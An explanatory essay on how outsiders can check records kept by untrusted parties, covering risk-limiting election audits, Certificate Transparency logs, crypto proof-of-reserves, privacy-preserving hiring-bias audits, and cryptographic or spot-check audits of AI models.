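The next step is to roll dice. In November 2026, randomly picked state employees in Georgia rolled 20 ten-sided dice to begin a record 20 risk-limiting audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Colorado also uses 20 rolls, and the digits become the starting number, or seed, for a program that picks the ballots. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) points out that nobody can predict the selection beforehand, but anyone who knows the seed can confirm that officials pulled the right ballots. It adds that officials should fix the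 order of the ballots before the roll, or a cheat could arrange for the audit to land on ballots that support a false result. A design called *SOBA* (2011) would let observers contribute to the seed, so a candidate who distrusts the dice could add a number of her own.

Suppose a town reports 51,000 votes for one candidate and 49,000 for the other, a margin of 2%. If a machine counted a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, correcting it would cut the margin by two. At least 1,000 of the 100,000 ballots must therefore be wrong for the reported winner not to have won. That is 1% of them, so the sampling formula gives 299 ballots. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes, derives a stopping rule that amounts to the same thing when the sample contains no errors. With a margin m, officials can stop after n ballots if

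(1 − m/2)^n ≤ 0.05.

With a margin of 10%, 59 ballots are enough.

Real samples contain a few errors, and under this simple version a single vote switched from loser to winner would force a full hand count. The notes therefore pad the assumed worst error slightly, which requires a larger initial sample. With 10% padding and a 2% margin, the town would need 329 ballots if the sample had no errors. It would need 395 if the machine had missed one vote for the loser, and 591 if it had given one of the loser's votes to the winner. If errors keep turning up, officials eventually count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

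The 5% in the rule is the risk limit. As *Auditing Elections* explains, if a full hand count would show a different winner, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to that count. This makes a wrong winner unlikely to go uncorrected, but it doesn't guarantee that every vote total is right.

Some voting systems can't link the machine's reading to a particular ballot. Officials then check whether the reported winner leads by enough in a sample of ballots, and a close race requires a much larger sample. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculated how many ballots an audit of the 2016 presidential election would need for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. An established method needed 148 ballots in California, where the margin was 32 points, and 96,608 in Florida, where it was 1.2 points. The paper's method needed about half as many. For Florida's margin,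 the stopping rule above would need only 482 ballots if they contained no errors.

Officials can also compare whole batches of ballots, but this requires checking many more ballots. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculated that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

All these methods assume that the paper ballots are genuine. If someone swapped the ballots before the audit, a perfect sample would confirm the wrong winner. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) therefore pairs the risk-limiting audit with a "compliance audit", in which people check the registration records, the number of ballots, the locks and the log of who handled the boxes. The list of ballots can also be wrong, and *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) proposes a statistical test for such errors.

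### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Paper ballots are physical records, but a company can edit a database without leaving a trace. Web security engineers have a way to make such edits visible.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's address to a cryptographic key. Companies and public bodies called certificate authorities issue these documents. In 2011, hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates that could have let them impersonate other websites. The break-in prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes a bad certificate visible to the people it could harm, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. The project's guide describes the steps roughly as follows.

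1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to public logs, which independent organisations run.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two of these promises.
3. The operator computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of every certificate. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until one fingerprint covers the whole log, and signs that one.
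4. Anyone can ask the operator to prove that a certificate is in the log, or that the log has only grown since an earlier date.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the logs and alert website owners to certificates they didn't ask for.

The blog post *Certificate Transparency* (alexrait, 2026) gives an example with four certificates. To prove that the third is in the log, the operator supplies the fingerprint of the fourth and the combined fingerprint of the first two. The checker computes the third certificate's fingerprint herself, combines it with the fourth's, and then combines the result with that of the first two. If the final fingerprint matches the one the operator signed, the third certificate is in the log. For a log of a million certificates, she would need only about 20 fingerprints.

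Suppose four more certificates arrive. The new overall fingerprint is a hash of the old one and the combined fingerprint of the four new certificates. A checker who kept the old fingerprint needs only that combined fingerprint to recompute the new overall one. If the operator had removed or changed any of the first four certificates, the checker's result would not match the operator's new overall fingerprint.

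An operator could still keep two logs and show one to the public and the other to a victim. Each log would pass both tests, so people have to compare the signed fingerprints they received to detect this.

Somebody also has to read the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the security company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs such logs and sells a monitoring service, didn't notice until other people reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses and that it had too many certificates to review by hand. It found no evidence that anybody had misused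 them, and Fina said they were for internal testing. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most software that looks up internet addresses doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

This is still a partial success, because outsiders found the problem in a public record, which visitors to a trust page can rarely do. But finding it took more than 18 months, and the company with the most to lose wasn't checking the record.

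A hiring log could work in a similar way, which would help reveal the deleted rows. The employer would give each applicant a receipt when she applied, publish the log's overall fingerprint every night, and let her check that her application was still there. Suppose the employer then deletes the applications of 36 rejected women. If each woman has a 10% chance of checking her receipt, there is a 98% chance that at least one finds her application missing. If each has only a 2% chance of checking, the chance of discovery falls to 52%, so a union might have to remind people to check.

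### What a layperson still takes on trust

A voter can watch someone roll dice and understand why nobody could have predicted the roll. But she probably can't judge the stopping rule, and she wasn't there when officials locked up the ballots. A browser user sees even less and relies on the browser's maker to reject unlogged certificates, on mathematicians' belief that nobody can forge a hash, and on monitors she has never heard of.

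When opponents can check a record, a layperson no longer has to rely on the person who keeps it. A losing candidate can hire a statistician to rerun the sample, and anyone who doubts one monitor can set up another. The layperson can reasonably trust a result that a capable opponent has tried and failed to disprove, but she needs to know that the opponent did try.

### Assets without debts

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold coins for their customers. After FTX, one of the largest, collapsed in November 2022, customers wanted to know whether other exchanges still had their money. Several exchanges hired outside firms to produce "proofs of reserves". CoinDesk's *Crypto Sector’s Reserve Reports Can’t Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023) mentions a report that Kraken held $19 billion in bitcoin and ether, and another from Crypto.com that its clients' assets were fully backed.

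It is fairly easy to verify that an exchange controls certain coins, because the bitcoin and ether ledgers are public, but much harder to verify what it owes. Suppose an exchange owes its customers $10 billion but has only $6 billion. It can borrow $4 billion of coins on Monday, show an accountant $10 billion on Tuesday and return the loan on Wednesday. The accountant's figure would be correct, but the customers would still be $4 billion short.

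Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, warned investors about cryptocurrency companies' proof-of-reserve reports in March 2023. According to PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), the reports probably left out liabilities, the assets they listed might be borrowed, and an exchange could lend or spend those assets the next day. In some engagements, the exchange's managers chose the accountant's procedures, and they could decide whether to publish the results. The staff concluded that the reports "do not provide any meaningful assurance to investors or the public". By then the audit firm Mazars had paused its work for all cryptocurrency clients, weeks after Binance hired it, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies*.

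Some exchanges now also let each customer check that the total owed includes her balance, using the same kind of tree of fingerprints as Certificate Transparency. This is an improvement because an exchange that left out many customers would risk one of them noticing. But it doesn't reveal what the exchange owes a lender who keeps quiet.

A hiring log has the same weakness. If a recruiter enters "withdrew" for a woman he rejected, a tamper-proof log will preserve the false entry.

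### Counting women without knowing who they are

Sometimes the record is missing because the law discourages keeping it. An employer in the EU that wants to test its hiring tool for ethnic bias needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but data-protection law generally bars employers from collecting this information. Asking applicants for consent rarely solves the problem, because they may fear being rejected if they refuse.

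*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round this using multi-party computation, in which two organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. After an applicant learns whether she got the job, an independent third party asks whether she will share her details. If she does, it splits them into two numbers, keeps one, sends the other to the employer and deletes the original.

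A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a woman, a man and another woman advanced, with each woman coded as 1 and each man as 0. The third party picks the random numbers 52, 17 and 88. It adds them to the codes and sends the employer the results, 53, 17 and 89, which total 159. It keeps −52, −17 and −88, which total −157. Adding the two totals gives 2, the number of women who advanced, but neither side can tell from its own numbers which two people were women. The real system needs more elaborate steps to handle several groups and to ignore people who declined. It creates dummy numbers for those who declined, so the employer can't tell who took part.

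The team tested the software on six months of data from a large European job site, covering 1,778,532 applications. Processing took about 46 minutes, which is fast enough for regular checks. On invented data, the encrypted results matched ordinary calculations almost exactly. The design also reports averages that count every workplace equally. For the two sites, the average impact ratio would be 0.67, compared with 0.89 when their data are combined.

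But the trial didn't include an independent third party, the part that matters most to an opponent. The company played that role itself, so it held both halves of the data. It used only age and gender, which candidates had already chosen to give the site. The privacy guarantee also assumes that both organisations follow the protocol and don't pool their numbers. The encryption protects applicants' privacy but doesn't check the hiring outcomes that the employer supplies, so if the employer leaves out rejected applicants, the resulting ratio will be precise but misleading.

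Voluntary answers can distort the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose that at site 2, everyone who advanced shares their details but only one in six of those rejected does. The figures would cover 15 women, of whom 6 advanced, and 25 men, of whom 18 advanced. The impact ratio would be 0.56 instead of 0.33, even though men and women with the same outcome responded at the same rate.

A companion survey of 833 job seekers in Europe, *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026), suggests what would persuade people to take part in such audits. Respondents trusted research centres more than commercial companies to do the monitoring. They put privacy first when asked directly, but the fairness goal and payment mattered more when they chose between realistic schemes. These choices were hypothetical, and someone who has just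 lost a job to another candidate may feel differently.

### Proofs about AI models

Cryptographers are also trying to stop a company from showing its auditor one model and using another on the public. In one approach, the company publishes a fingerprint of its model, which commits it to that version. It can later supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify a calculation without seeing the model or the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer also commits to its training data and proves that the model was trained on it. Auditors can then ask questions about the model or the data.

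These methods work best on small models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) tested a framework for such audits on a financial-risk case, but left industry trials and fairness checks for future work. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) argues that zero-knowledge proofs still require far too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. It recommends running the model inside a protected part of a computer chip, which signs a statement of exactly what it ran. This takes much less computation, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

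A cheaper method needs no cryptography beyond a fair draw. To estimate a model's error rate to within five percentage points, an auditor would have to examine about 385 cases, which is expensive if experts must judge each one. Instead, she can draw the cases, have the company judge them all, and recheck 59 of them at random. To shift the result by five points, the company would have to misreport at least 5% of the cases, and 59 checks would have at least a 95% chance of catching one of these. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, analyse this kind of spot check and prove that the auditor can't do much better. Doubling the precision requires the company to judge four times as many cases, but the auditor only has to recheck twice as many.

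The analysis assumes that the auditor draws the cases after the company has finalized the model, and that the company doesn't change it afterwards. The version that allows for honest disagreement between the two sides works only if the error the auditor wants to catch is more than twice their average disagreement. If they disagree on 3% of cases, she can't use it to catch an exaggeration of five percentage points. Disagreement on whether an answer is offensive, or whether an applicant is qualified, could easily exceed 3%.

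*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that technical methods for verifying AI rest on shared assumptions that researchers haven't examined, and that dishonest companies could exploit the gaps. For example, a vendor might validly prove that its model selects men and women at similar rates with the standard cut-off score. If the manager at site 2 had set a higher cut-off, the proof wouldn't show applicants whether the rates were similar there.
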